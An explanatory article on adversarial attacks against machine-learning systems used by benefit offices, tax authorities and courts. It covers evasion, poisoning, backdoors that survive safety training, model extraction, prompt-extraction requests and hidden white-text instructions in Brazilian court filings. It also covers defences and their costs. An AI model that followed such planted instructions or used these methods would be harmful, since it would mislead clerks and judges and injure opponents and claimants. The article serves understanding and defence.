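# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning decision systems in law and government, and the injustice their failures cause

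## How learned systems decide, and what it means to attack one

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from being fitted to example data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Courts, police forces, benefit offices and tax authorities use learned models to match faces, check identities, score the risk of fraud and summarise filings. An adversarial attack on such a model is a deliberate change to its inputs, training data or surroundings, meant to make it fail in a chosen way. The attacker may be a fraudster trying to avoid detection or someone trying to cast suspicion on another person.

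Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish between attacks carried out on government offices, attacks shown only in experiments, and accidental errors. Any of these could lead to an innocent person losing money or liberty, but claims about each need different evidence. For example, a laboratory demonstration that glasses can fool a face-matching system does not show that anyone has fooled a police force that way.

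### From a record to a decision

Suppose that a woman claims unemployment benefit from an office that runs a fraud model. The figures here are invented, and real models use many more. The office's software first turns her record into features, the numbers the model uses. Two other claims use the same bank account as hers, she has changed address three times in the past year, and she registered with the office one year ago.

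The model then combines the features into a score. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models, each feature has a weight, and the program adds the weighted features to a constant:

z = −3 + (1.2 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) − (0.4 × 1) = 0.5

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts that sum, z, into a score between 0 and 1. Her score is 0.62. The office has set its threshold, the score above which the system acts, at 0.6, so the software puts her claim on a list. An official reads the list, stops her payments and sends her a letter.

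A training algorithm set the 1.2, not a programmer. An engineer gave the algorithm thousands of old claims, each labeled "fraud" or "not fraud" by an earlier investigation, and it adjusted the weights until the scores fitted the labels as closely as possible. If the earlier investigators looked for fraud mainly among people who shared bank accounts, they found it mainly there, and the weight on shared accounts reflects that focus. The features also leave out innocent explanations. For example, the woman may share an account with two sisters who lost their jobs at the same factory.

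A decision system is the model together with the threshold, staff and procedure that turn its output into an act affecting someone. If a manager had set the threshold at 0.7, she would never have heard from the office. The official could also have telephoned her before stopping the money. If she is innocent, she is a false positive, meaning an innocent or eligible person whom the system flags, matches or accuses. What happens to her then depends on contestation, which is her practical ability to learn of the decision, see the grounds for it and have it overturned.

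Face recognition works the same way. The record is a photograph, the features are a long list of numbers computed from the face, and the score is a measure of similarity. A language model that summarises court filings is different because it has no visible score or threshold. It produces text, and a clerk or judge decides how far to rely on it.

### Faulty code and sound code

A software bug is a fault in written code that makes a program depart from what its designers intended. For example, a bug could make the benefit office's program read 3 April as 4 March, and so classify the woman as having worked while claiming. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024), a classification of security bugs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a bug as a defect in code or specification. It describes a vulnerability as a chain in which the bug causes an error, that error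 becomes the fault in the next step, and the last error allows a security failure. Resolving the vulnerability requires finding and fixing the root cause, which also resolves any other vulnerabilities that share it.

Suppose a fraudster whose record matches the woman's opens his own bank account. The first feature drops from two to zero, which lowers z to −1.9 and the score to 0.13. The program ran as written, and an engineer would find no defect in it. The fraudster has exploited the difference between fraud, which the office wanted to detect, and the pattern the model measures, which went with fraud in old claims.

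The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists altered inputs that cause "an otherwise properly performing system to err" as one kind of attack on machine learning. CSET says that patches for such weaknesses often fix them only in part, and are expensive or considerably reduce performance. The benefit office, for example, could raise the weight on changes of address to catch the fraudster, but it would then flag more honest people who have moved house. CSET's *Hacking AI* adds that developers often cannot patch these weaknesses the way they patch ordinary software, and that some of the attacks need little or no access to the system.

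The line between a bug and an attack is not always sharp. Bojanova's definition of a bug includes defects of specification, so one could argue that a model that can be fooled by a new bank account was badly specified. That is hard to show, because training examples stand in for a specification. Nobody has written down the right score for every possible claim, so nobody can point to where the program departs from it. Attackers also use ordinary bugs against learned systems, for instance to get into the computers that run them. In July 2022, CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center held an expert workshop on the open question of how far standard cybersecurity processes can handle the newer weaknesses (CSET, 2023).

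The woman with the score of 0.62 fits neither description. Nobody attacked the model, and the code worked as intended. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, excludes this kind of inaccuracy, so a model could withstand every attack it describes and still accuse the wrong people.

### The families of attack

The NIST taxonomy separates predictive models, which output a label or a number, from generative models, which output text, images or other media. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on both by the attacker's goal. An availability attack stops other people from getting useful service from the system, an integrity attack makes it produce the output the attacker chose, and a privacy attack extracts information its owner meant to keep private. Attacks on generative models can have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker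 gets around restrictions on what the model may produce.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the strongest opponent, though an ordinary member of the public is closer to a black-box attacker.

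| Family | What the attacker wants | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong output for a particular input | The input at the moment of decision | Anything from the whole model to its answers alone |
| Poisoning | A model that is useless in general, or wrong in chosen cases | Some of the training data or labels, or the model itself | Varies; the crudest methods need little |
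| Privacy attacks | Facts about the training data or the model | The ability to submit queries | Often only the answers |
| Supply-chain attacks | Hidden behaviour in a model on which others will build | A pre-trained model, or the data behind it | The component, but not necessarily its later use |
| Direct prompting, including prompt injection | Forbidden output or confidential text | The user's own messages | Often nothing that trial and error will not supply |
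| Indirect prompt injection | False, missing or leaked output in someone else's session | A document or web page that the model will take in | What the model is likely to read |

Evasion alters the input to a trained model. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change may be too slight for a human to notice. An attacker who sees only the model's answers can find one by trial and error, which typically takes recent methods fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, devise an attack on it and use that attack on the real one. Attackers outside the laboratory seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring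 images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. A man on a police watch list might wear specially printed spectacle frames so that a camera's software fails to match him.

Poisoning alters the data from which a model learns. Some poisoning degrades the model for everyone. Targeted poisoning changes its output for a few chosen cases or, in one variant, for a whole subpopulation with shared features. The simplest technique is label flipping, in which the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels. For example, if officials recorded false findings of fraud against claimants from one district, the next version of the model would learn to give claimants from that district higher fraud scores. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers have poisoned face recognition systems so that sunglasses or earrings act as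 the trigger. An identity check with this flaw would work normally unless someone wore the chosen item.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning attacks hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training process. They document attacks on a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from what outsiders sent them. A risk model that an agency retrains each year on its own case files also keeps learning from new data, but more slowly, and most of the people who can write to those files are agency staff.

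Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data without changing the model's decisions. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Someone with access to a model trained on fraud investigations might learn this way whether a neighbour had been under investigation. Other attacks recover the contents of records, or general facts about the training data, such as the share of people in it with some sensitive attribute. Model extraction reconstructs a model's behaviour by querying it and recording its answers. The model in the benefit example has four unknowns (three weights and a constant), so if the office's website returned exact scores, an outsider could recover the whole model by submitting four well-chosen test claims and solving the resulting equations. Large neural networks are harder to recover exactly, and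 the attacker generally settles for a copy that performs about as well. The copy is usually a means to another end, such as practising evasion attacks in private.

Developers of generative systems commonly start from a model that someone else trained on data from across the internet, which exposes them to supply-chain attacks. An attacker may publish a pre-trained model containing a backdoor, or buy a web domain that a training dataset draws from and replace its content. Researchers have found backdoors that persist after a developer trains the model further for its own purposes, and even after safety training. A tax authority that adapted such a model to summarise returns could inherit a backdoor that makes any return containing a trigger phrase look compliant.

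Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. A taxpayer might tell a tax office's chatbot to ignore its instructions and print the confidential prompt that guides it. In one set of experiments, a small fixed list of requests extracted more than 60 per cent of such prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. In indirect injection, a third party plants the instructions in material that the model will process for someone else. A litigant could hide a line in a filing that tells the clerk's summarising tool to leave out the other side's best argument. The attack works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Researchers have shown that indirect injection can produce false summaries and suppress chosen sources.

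### Who gains and who is hurt

This taxonomy sorts attacks by their effect on the system. It classes both a fraudulent claim that gets approved and an honest claim that comes under suspicion because of a doctored input as integrity violations, though the first attack helps the claimant and the second harms them. In law and government, it is therefore useful to sort attacks also by who benefits and who is harmed.

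People often deceive these systems for their own benefit. Vassilev and colleagues report that during the second half of 2020, ID.me, an identity-checking service that several US state workforce agencies relied on, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of others to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. The first loss is to public funds, but other people may also be harmed. Someone whose face and name an impostor has used can find that the office has already paid a claim in her name, and an agency that tightens its checks in response will turn away more genuine applicants.

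A third party may instead make the system accuse someone else. The printed spectacle frames that let a wearer escape recognition can, in a different design, make the software identify the wearer as another particular person. In a closely analogous early experiment, researchers poisoned a spam filter by writing "spam" messages full of words from legitimate mail, so that the filter learned to block legitimate mail. Indirect prompt injection can also harm someone other than the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues observe that its victim is often the model's primary user. In a courthouse that user is a clerk, but the person who loses the case is the attacker's opponent, who never touched the system and may not know that it exists.

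There is little evidence for this second pattern. In none of the listed real-world cases of evasion and poisoning did an attacker induce a system to accuse an innocent person. Such attacks may be rare, or they may go unrecognised, because the accused person receives the same letter or faces the same arrest whether an attacker caused the false match or the model made the error on its own.

An insider who corrupts the system can spare a friend or flag an enemy. Officials and contractors can reach the labels, training data, weights and source code, which outsiders usually cannot. If an official rewrites a rule in ordinary software, an auditor can read the changed line, but weights are much harder to inspect. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work on backdoors that no examination of the model could reveal. If such backdoors prove practical, it would be more important to guard against insiders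 throughout the supply chain.

### Why most of the people flagged may be innocent

A system can accuse thousands of innocent people even when nobody attacks it. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 commit fraud, and a system catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It would flag 950 fraudsters and 9,990 innocent people.

- Of the 1,000 fraudsters it flags 950 and misses 50.
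- Of the 999,000 others it flags 9,990.

That makes 10,940 people on the list, of whom 950, or 8.7 per cent, are guilty. The 95 per cent was the chance that a fraudster gets flagged, which is easy to mistake for the chance that a flagged person is a fraudster. The two differ because honest people outnumber fraudsters 999 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest yields more people than a high success rate among the guilty. The system still classifies about 99 per cent of the population correctly, but a system that flagged no one would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

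Better detection hardly helps. If the system caught every fraudster, the share of people on the list who were guilty would rise only to 9.1 per cent. For half of them to be guilty, the share of innocent people flagged would have to fall from 1 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent. Prevalence matters as much. If one person in a hundred committed fraud, about 49 per cent of the people on the list would be guilty at the original error rates.

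A second check can make the list much more accurate if its errors are independent of the software's. If an investigator with the same error rates as the software examines everyone on the list, about 900 fraudsters and 100 innocent people remain, so nine in ten of the accused are guilty. But if the investigator looks at the same shared bank account and the same three addresses and draws the same conclusion, the errors are not independent, and most of the improvement disappears. The protection a human reviewer gives therefore depends on whether the reviewer looks at anything the model did not.

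An attack on particular people would barely change these totals. If an attacker got another 100 innocent people flagged, the guilty share of the list would fall from 8.7 per cent to 8.6. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in the standard measures of performance, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

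## Adversarial examples: what the experiments showed and how far defences work

The fraudster in the benefit-office example fooled a three-feature model with one large change, a new bank account. A model that processes photographs has thousands of features because the brightness of each pixel counts as one. An attacker can change the model's output by altering many pixels slightly. Two research groups published experiments of this kind in 2013.

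### The first experiments

One group wanted to know how easily criminals could get malicious PDF files past detectors that had learned from examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, the online copy of their 2013 paper, describe an attacker who starts with a malicious file and searches for the altered version with the lowest score, while staying within a set distance of the original:

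minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here x⁰ is the original file, x is the altered one, g is the detector's score and d is the distance between the two files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file, and the researchers set the threshold so that the detectors would wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector, which adds up weighted features as the benefit office's model does.

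The other group studied neural networks, which are learned models that pass an input through layers of small weighted sums. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded with every picture they tried, and the changes were hard to see. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label every picture in one set an ostrich. The term "adversarial example" comes from their paper.

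The researchers also compared their alterations with random noise. On handwritten digits, alterations averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. A poor scan or a smudge is therefore unlikely to have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

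### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts from linear models. Write w for the list of weights, x for the features and η for the attacker's changes. The new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

so the attacker wants w·η to be as large as possible. If no feature may move by more than ε, the best choice is to move every feature by exactly ε in whichever direction its weight rewards, or η = ε × sign(w). With n features and weights of average size m, the score then rises by ε × m × n. Adding more features leaves the limit on each change where it was, but the total effect grows in proportion to their number.

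Suppose the benefit office also runs a model that picks out claims for immediate payment. It has 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and one claimant's score is 0.5 below the threshold. Changing one feature by 0.06 in the helpful direction raises his score by only 0.006, but changing all 100 that way raises it by 0.6, so the office pays him immediately. If he changed all 100 by the same amount in random directions, the effects would mostly cancel, and his score would typically change by only 0.06.

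A neural network has no single list of weights to read off. Software can compute its gradient, however, which is the rate at which the network's error would change as each feature changes. Goodfellow and his co-authors used the gradient in place of the weights, in what they called the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J measures the error, θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. With ε at 0.25, this single step made one neural network misclassify 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits. It also raised a logistic regression's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent on the task of telling 3s from 7s.

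This account follows from simple arithmetic for a linear score, but researchers dispute whether it explains neural networks. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly near an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crossed many regions, each with a different linear rule. The attack works whether or not the account is right. Other kinds of model are also vulnerable. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, list logistic regression and decision trees among the models that researchers have fooled, so an agency does not avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model.

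### Attacks with less and less access

The fast method takes one step and assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout. An iterative attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, until the score stops improving. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance, the attacker moves back to the nearest permitted point. Biggio and his co-authors used this approach in 2013, and Kurakin and colleagues later made the fast method iterative, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Iterative attacks take longer to compute but find adversarial examples that a single step misses.

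Both kinds need the model's gradient, which a member of the public does not have. An attacker without it can make the example on another model, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning they fool models they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for one network and gave them to a smaller network of the same type, which got 20.3 per cent wrong. The larger network got 6.6 per cent of the smaller one's adversarial digits wrong, and the error rate across all the pairs of models they tried ranged from 2 to 87 per cent. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported that one faint pattern could make a network mislabel most photographs, and that the same pattern worked well on other networks. Someone who finds such a pattern can give it to people who know nothing about machine learning.

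An attacker can improve the chance of success by building a substitute that imitates the target. Biggio and colleagues gave a simulated attacker 100 PDF files and the detector's classification of each. The attacker trained a substitute detector on this data, designed an attack against it and then used that attack on the real detector. It succeeded only slightly less often than an attack with full knowledge of the target. Attackers have done worse in other tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites an evaluation under realistic conditions in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for those with full knowledge.

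The attacker can also search by trial and error on the real system, changing a feature, submitting the input and keeping the change if the score improves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one instead of computing a gradient. How practical this is depends on what the system returns. Exact scores would reveal the whole model, as in the three-feature example. If the office sends a letter six weeks later that reads "approved" or "refused", a lone claimant learns almost nothing, though a gang filing hundreds of claims under stolen names would learn more.

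### When the input is a form or a text

Most of these experiments used images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly. A claim form is harder to adjust this way. The number of children must be a whole number, earnings must match the employer's records, and a new address may also change the rent and the district. If the claimant in the example controls only 20 of the 100 features, moving each by 0.06 adds just 0.12, and he would have to move each by 0.25 to reach the threshold.

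*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, points out that a change to the features matters only if the attacker can produce a real file that has those features. The researchers in the PDF experiment met this condition by allowing their attacker only to add material, because removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file. The attacker could still insert comments or blank pages, which are common in harmless documents, and these additions were enough for the attack to succeed. The researchers warn that it is harder to produce a file to match some features, such as counts of short sequences of characters, because one edit changes several counts at once.

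In another respect, a form is easier to attack than a photograph. Researchers usually require that a change be too small to notice, but *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers don't have to meet this requirement. An official who receives a form has no original to compare it with, so one large lie in a field that nobody checks works as well as many small ones. The claimant can tell that lie without using any mathematics.

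An attacker can often fool a model that reads text by adding harmless-looking passages and leaving the incriminating part unchanged. Raff and colleagues describe how two researchers reverse-engineered Cylance, an antivirus product that used a learned model, and found pieces of text that it treated as signs of a harmless program. Pasting them into malicious files made the product classify those files as harmless. Spammers have long padded their messages with innocent words for the same reason. A taxpayer might likewise fill the explanatory notes on a return with phrases that are common in returns the authority accepted. None of the experiments described here used benefit claims or tax returns, so their success rates may not hold for those documents.

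### Training on attacks, and the defences that failed

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training. During training, the engineer's software attacks the model as it currently stands, adds the resulting adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, and adjusts the weights. It then attacks the adjusted model, and so on. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, credits Madry and colleagues with the standard formulation:

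min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no element of δ larger than ε

The inner part finds the worst permitted change δ for each training example, and the outer part looks for weights that keep the error low under that change. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on their one-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. When the trained network was wrong, its confidence remained high, averaging 81.4 per cent. Raff and his co-authors put the method's extra computation at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training.

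A model trained against one attack may have learned to resist only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on a network trained with one-step attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs showing ten kinds of object. The network classified 84.89 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but none under AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks. Testing it only on unaltered pictures would not have revealed this weakness.

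Many published defences failed in a related way. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made it hard to compute a useful gradient, so that attacks which follow the gradient got lost, but the adversarial examples were still there. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways in which this can happen:

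- The defence includes a step that has no usable gradient.
- It adds randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next.
- It feeds the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient explodes or shrinks to nothing.

Athalye and his co-authors worked out a way to attack each type of defence. A defence can also accidentally hide the direction an attacker's search needs to follow. In the 2013 PDF experiment, neural networks at first looked much safer than the other detectors because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the search had no direction to follow. The attack began to work when the researchers also steered the search towards files that resembled known harmless ones.

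Re-testing has since become routine, but it has not settled how well defences work. According to *Auto-ART*, the creators of AutoAttack re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that most of the original papers had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. Researchers also began using five warning signs of obfuscated gradients as a checklist. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass the checklist and still owe its apparent strength to obfuscation. An agency whose supplier claims that a product "withstood adversarial testing" should therefore ask who designed the attacks and whether the attacks were designed for that product.

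### Guarantees from random noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the output, whatever method the attacker uses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain such a proof for any classifier f. They make many copies of the input, add random noise to each, run f on all of them and return the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, the combined answer stays the same for every change shorter than

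R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the features. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.841 becomes 1 and 0.159 becomes −1.

The certified radius can be calculated for the claimant who is 0.5 below the threshold for immediate payment, with σ set to 0.5. The squares of his 100 weights of ±0.1 sum to 1, so the noise makes his score vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 too. He stays below the threshold in 84.1 per cent of the noisy copies, which gives a certified radius of (0.5/2) × (1 + 1) = 0.5. For a linear score, this is exactly his distance from the threshold. His attack moved 100 features by 0.06 each, so its length is 0.6, just outside the certified radius.

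Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for real networks, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from samples, and the guarantee holds with very high probability instead of certainty. The certified sizes were also small. A change of length 1 is enough to shift 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, their best model for a radius of 0.5 classified 67 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and could certify a correct answer for 49 per cent. For their best model at a radius of 3, the figures were 44 and 12 per cent.

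Those accuracies date from 2019, but the shape of the guaranteed region also limits the method's use for forms. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that smoothing with ordinary noise certifies only a round region, in which every direction counts equally, though researchers have developed versions for other shapes. A round region gives one more child the same weight as one more unit of rent, and much of it consists of claims that nobody could submit. The guarantee also holds when the model is wrong. If the smoothed model flags an innocent woman, the guarantee means only that small changes to her record would not clear her.

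### What robustness costs

Papers on defences usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, which hides how much accuracy they all lose. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, with ordinary models. The table gives the percentage of pictures in each dataset that the best ordinary model and the most robust model classified correctly. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

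| Image set | Permitted change per pixel, out of 255 | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the easiest of these sets, the most robust model still misclassifies one picture in four when an attacker can change each pixel by about 3 per cent of its range. Without any attack, that model misclassifies 6.4 per cent of pictures, compared with 0.5 per cent for the best ordinary model.

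Some of the gap arises because the two columns compare different network designs. On ImageNet, robust models averaged 17.9 points below the best ordinary model but only 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same design. Progress also seems to have slowed, since the newest model on the leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024. More recent papers on smaller networks report lower figures. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes in its comparisons a 2026 method that correctly classified 86.4 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and between 48 and 60 per cent of altered ones, depending on the attack.

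### The case for doing without robust models

If robustness has such large drawbacks, an agency needs a good reason to pursue it, and some researchers doubt that most organisations have one. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research has concentrated on attacks that criminals do not use, and that real attackers use simple tactics against learned models. Their work is the source of Vassilev and colleagues' example of phishing pages that got past a commercial detector through cropping and blurring. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients to evade a system that detects network intrusions, but it relies on the earlier work for this claim and so adds little independent evidence. Successful evasions also tend to go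 unrecorded, and a record of one does not necessarily show how the attacker found it.

Raff and colleagues add an argument from cost. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume, generously to robustness, that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is no more likely to err on an attack than on anything else. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

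A × p = z

If an ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks make up 1 per cent of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth having, so it can lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Robust models lose several times that on image benchmarks, even before counting the cost of training.

They also argue that anyone able to mount the most powerful attacks usually has an easier option. An intruder who can alter a scan on a hospital's computers so that software misreads it could simply change the diagnosis in the patient's record. The same reasoning applies to a corrupt official with access to a benefit office's files.

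They recommend countering the remaining attacks by changing the system around the model. An office can require registration before anyone submits an input, which makes repeated queries harder. It can add fixed rules that are hard to satisfy dishonestly, and it can retrain the model regularly so that an attack soon stops working. It can also check a random sample of decisions thoroughly, which puts an upper limit on how common attacks can be. Raff and his co-authors reviewed eight reported attacks and found that measures of this type were needed for most of them. Robust models mattered mainly where attackers had already stolen data or, as with Cylance, could obtain the product and examine it.

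### How far the argument applies to public decisions

For risk scores computed from forms, the sceptics have a good case. Claimants cannot see the gradient and get few chances to query the model, and an official can check many of the fields against other records. If a false statement of income produces a wrong score, getting the figure from the employer would probably do more good than adversarial training, because robustness to tiny changes in every feature would not protect the model against that lie.

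The break-even formula also does not account for who is harmed by the mistakes, and in a public office that can make robustness look even worse. Suppose the office receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 10,000 are attacks. The ordinary model makes 49,500 mistakes on the other 990,000 claims and lets all 10,000 attacks through. A robust model at the break-even accuracy of 94.05 per cent lets only 595 attacks through but makes 58,905 mistakes on the other claims. Both models make 59,500 mistakes in total, but the robust model wrongly decides the claims of 9,405 more people who made no attack.

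The assumption that all mistakes cost the same may also be wrong in the other direction. Raff and his co-authors note that an attack can cost far more than an ordinary error, for example when the money goes abroad and cannot be recovered. If it costs ten times as much, the robust model can lose 8.7 points under the same calculation, instead of 0.95. An agency that estimates these costs from its own accounts will count stolen money, but it may leave out the harm to a person whom an attacker has caused the system to accuse. That person's lost income or time in custody belongs in the calculation, and could justify a robust model when the agency's financial losses alone would not.

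Raff and his co-authors qualify their advice for governments. They say these attacks are a special risk for governments and their suppliers, as well as for banks and companies whose models other businesses build on, partly because foreign states have the resources to try many routes at once. They recommend that these organisations list their models and the plausible attacks on each, then make the models at highest risk more robust. Face matching is a stronger candidate for this work than a form-based risk score, because the person in front of the camera partly controls the image and an attacker may be able to practise on a copy of the same commercial product.

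Changes to the surrounding system can harm people too. Fraudsters fooled a Chinese tax office with stolen photographs, and Raff and his co-authors suggest that the office should have required people to register in person and issued them cryptographic keys. They accept that such measures can inconvenience users. This is a more serious problem for a public service than for a company, because a disabled claimant who cannot travel to the benefit office cannot go elsewhere as a customer could.

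Random checks avoid most of this burden, and they replace a guess about p with a measurement. If investigators examine 2,000 randomly chosen payments and find no attack, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.15 per cent of its payments resulted from attacks. Like any second check, this works only if the investigators use evidence that the claimant did not supply. A sample of payments would also miss anyone whom an attack had caused the system to refuse or accuse, so the office would have to sample refusals and accusations separately.

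## Hidden instructions in court filings

Some courts now use language models to summarise filings or help draft decisions. This lets a lawyer put whole pages of text into a model's input, whereas a benefit claimant can change only a few fields on a form. In 2026 Brazilian courts found dozens of filings containing hidden instructions for such software. These were attempts at indirect prompt injection in real cases, though they did not necessarily succeed.

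### How a document becomes a command

Suppose a clerk asks the court's tool to summarise an appeal. The tool combines the developer's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the appeal into one text, then splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it and repeats until the summary is complete. All the tokens go through the same calculation, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark where the appeal begins and ends, and can train the model to ignore commands between the marks. But the model learns this from examples, and it can still follow such a command by mistake.

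*O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), by the research centre of the Minas Gerais state courts (CIJMG), describes the weakness as an inability to tell a system's instructions from the data that users supply. But according to *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), a technical note from Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) to all the courts it supervises, whether a model obeys filed text or analyses it depends partly on how engineers have built the system around it.

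In a similar but older attack on databases, a visitor to a website types a database command into the box for a name, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model takes in both commands and data as text, so that remedy isn't available. Daniel Sagin, who chairs the artificial intelligence commission of the Mato Grosso bar, writes in *Quando a petição vira armadilha* that no AI system is immune to this kind of attack.

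Injected instructions are harder to filter out of legal documents because a petition consists largely of requests that the court do something. A filter that removed every command would remove the substance of the case. An injection differs from an ordinary request in that the author concealed it or addressed it to a machine.

Instructions are easy to hide in a filing because people and software read files differently. A person sees the displayed page, while most AI systems, Sagin explains, extract the characters stored in a PDF or word-processor file and largely ignore their colour, size and position. The software can therefore read white letters on a white background that a judge cannot see. Anyone can reveal this hidden text by copying all of the document's text into a plain text editor. Software that works from a picture of the page would miss white text as a person does, but Sagin says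 that few systems read files this way when the stored characters are available.

### The Parauapebas case

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the northern state of Pará, issued what Sagin calls Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. A man who had operated tractors and other machines on a farm wanted the court to recognise him as an employee and award him overtime, hazard pay and other sums, in a claim worth R$842,500. His employer never filed a defence, and the judge granted part of the claim.

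The petition that opened the case contained an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI reading it to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the worker's documents.

The judge and the two lawyers who had signed the petition disagreed about whose AI the hidden command was meant for. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, the judge held that the lawyers had targeted any AI tool used by the other side or the court, to produce a weak defence or a compromised draft judgment. The lawyers denied any intention to manipulate judicial decisions. As quoted in O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they said the command concerned the defence, which lawyers, not judges, write, and that they were trying to protect their client "from the AI itself".

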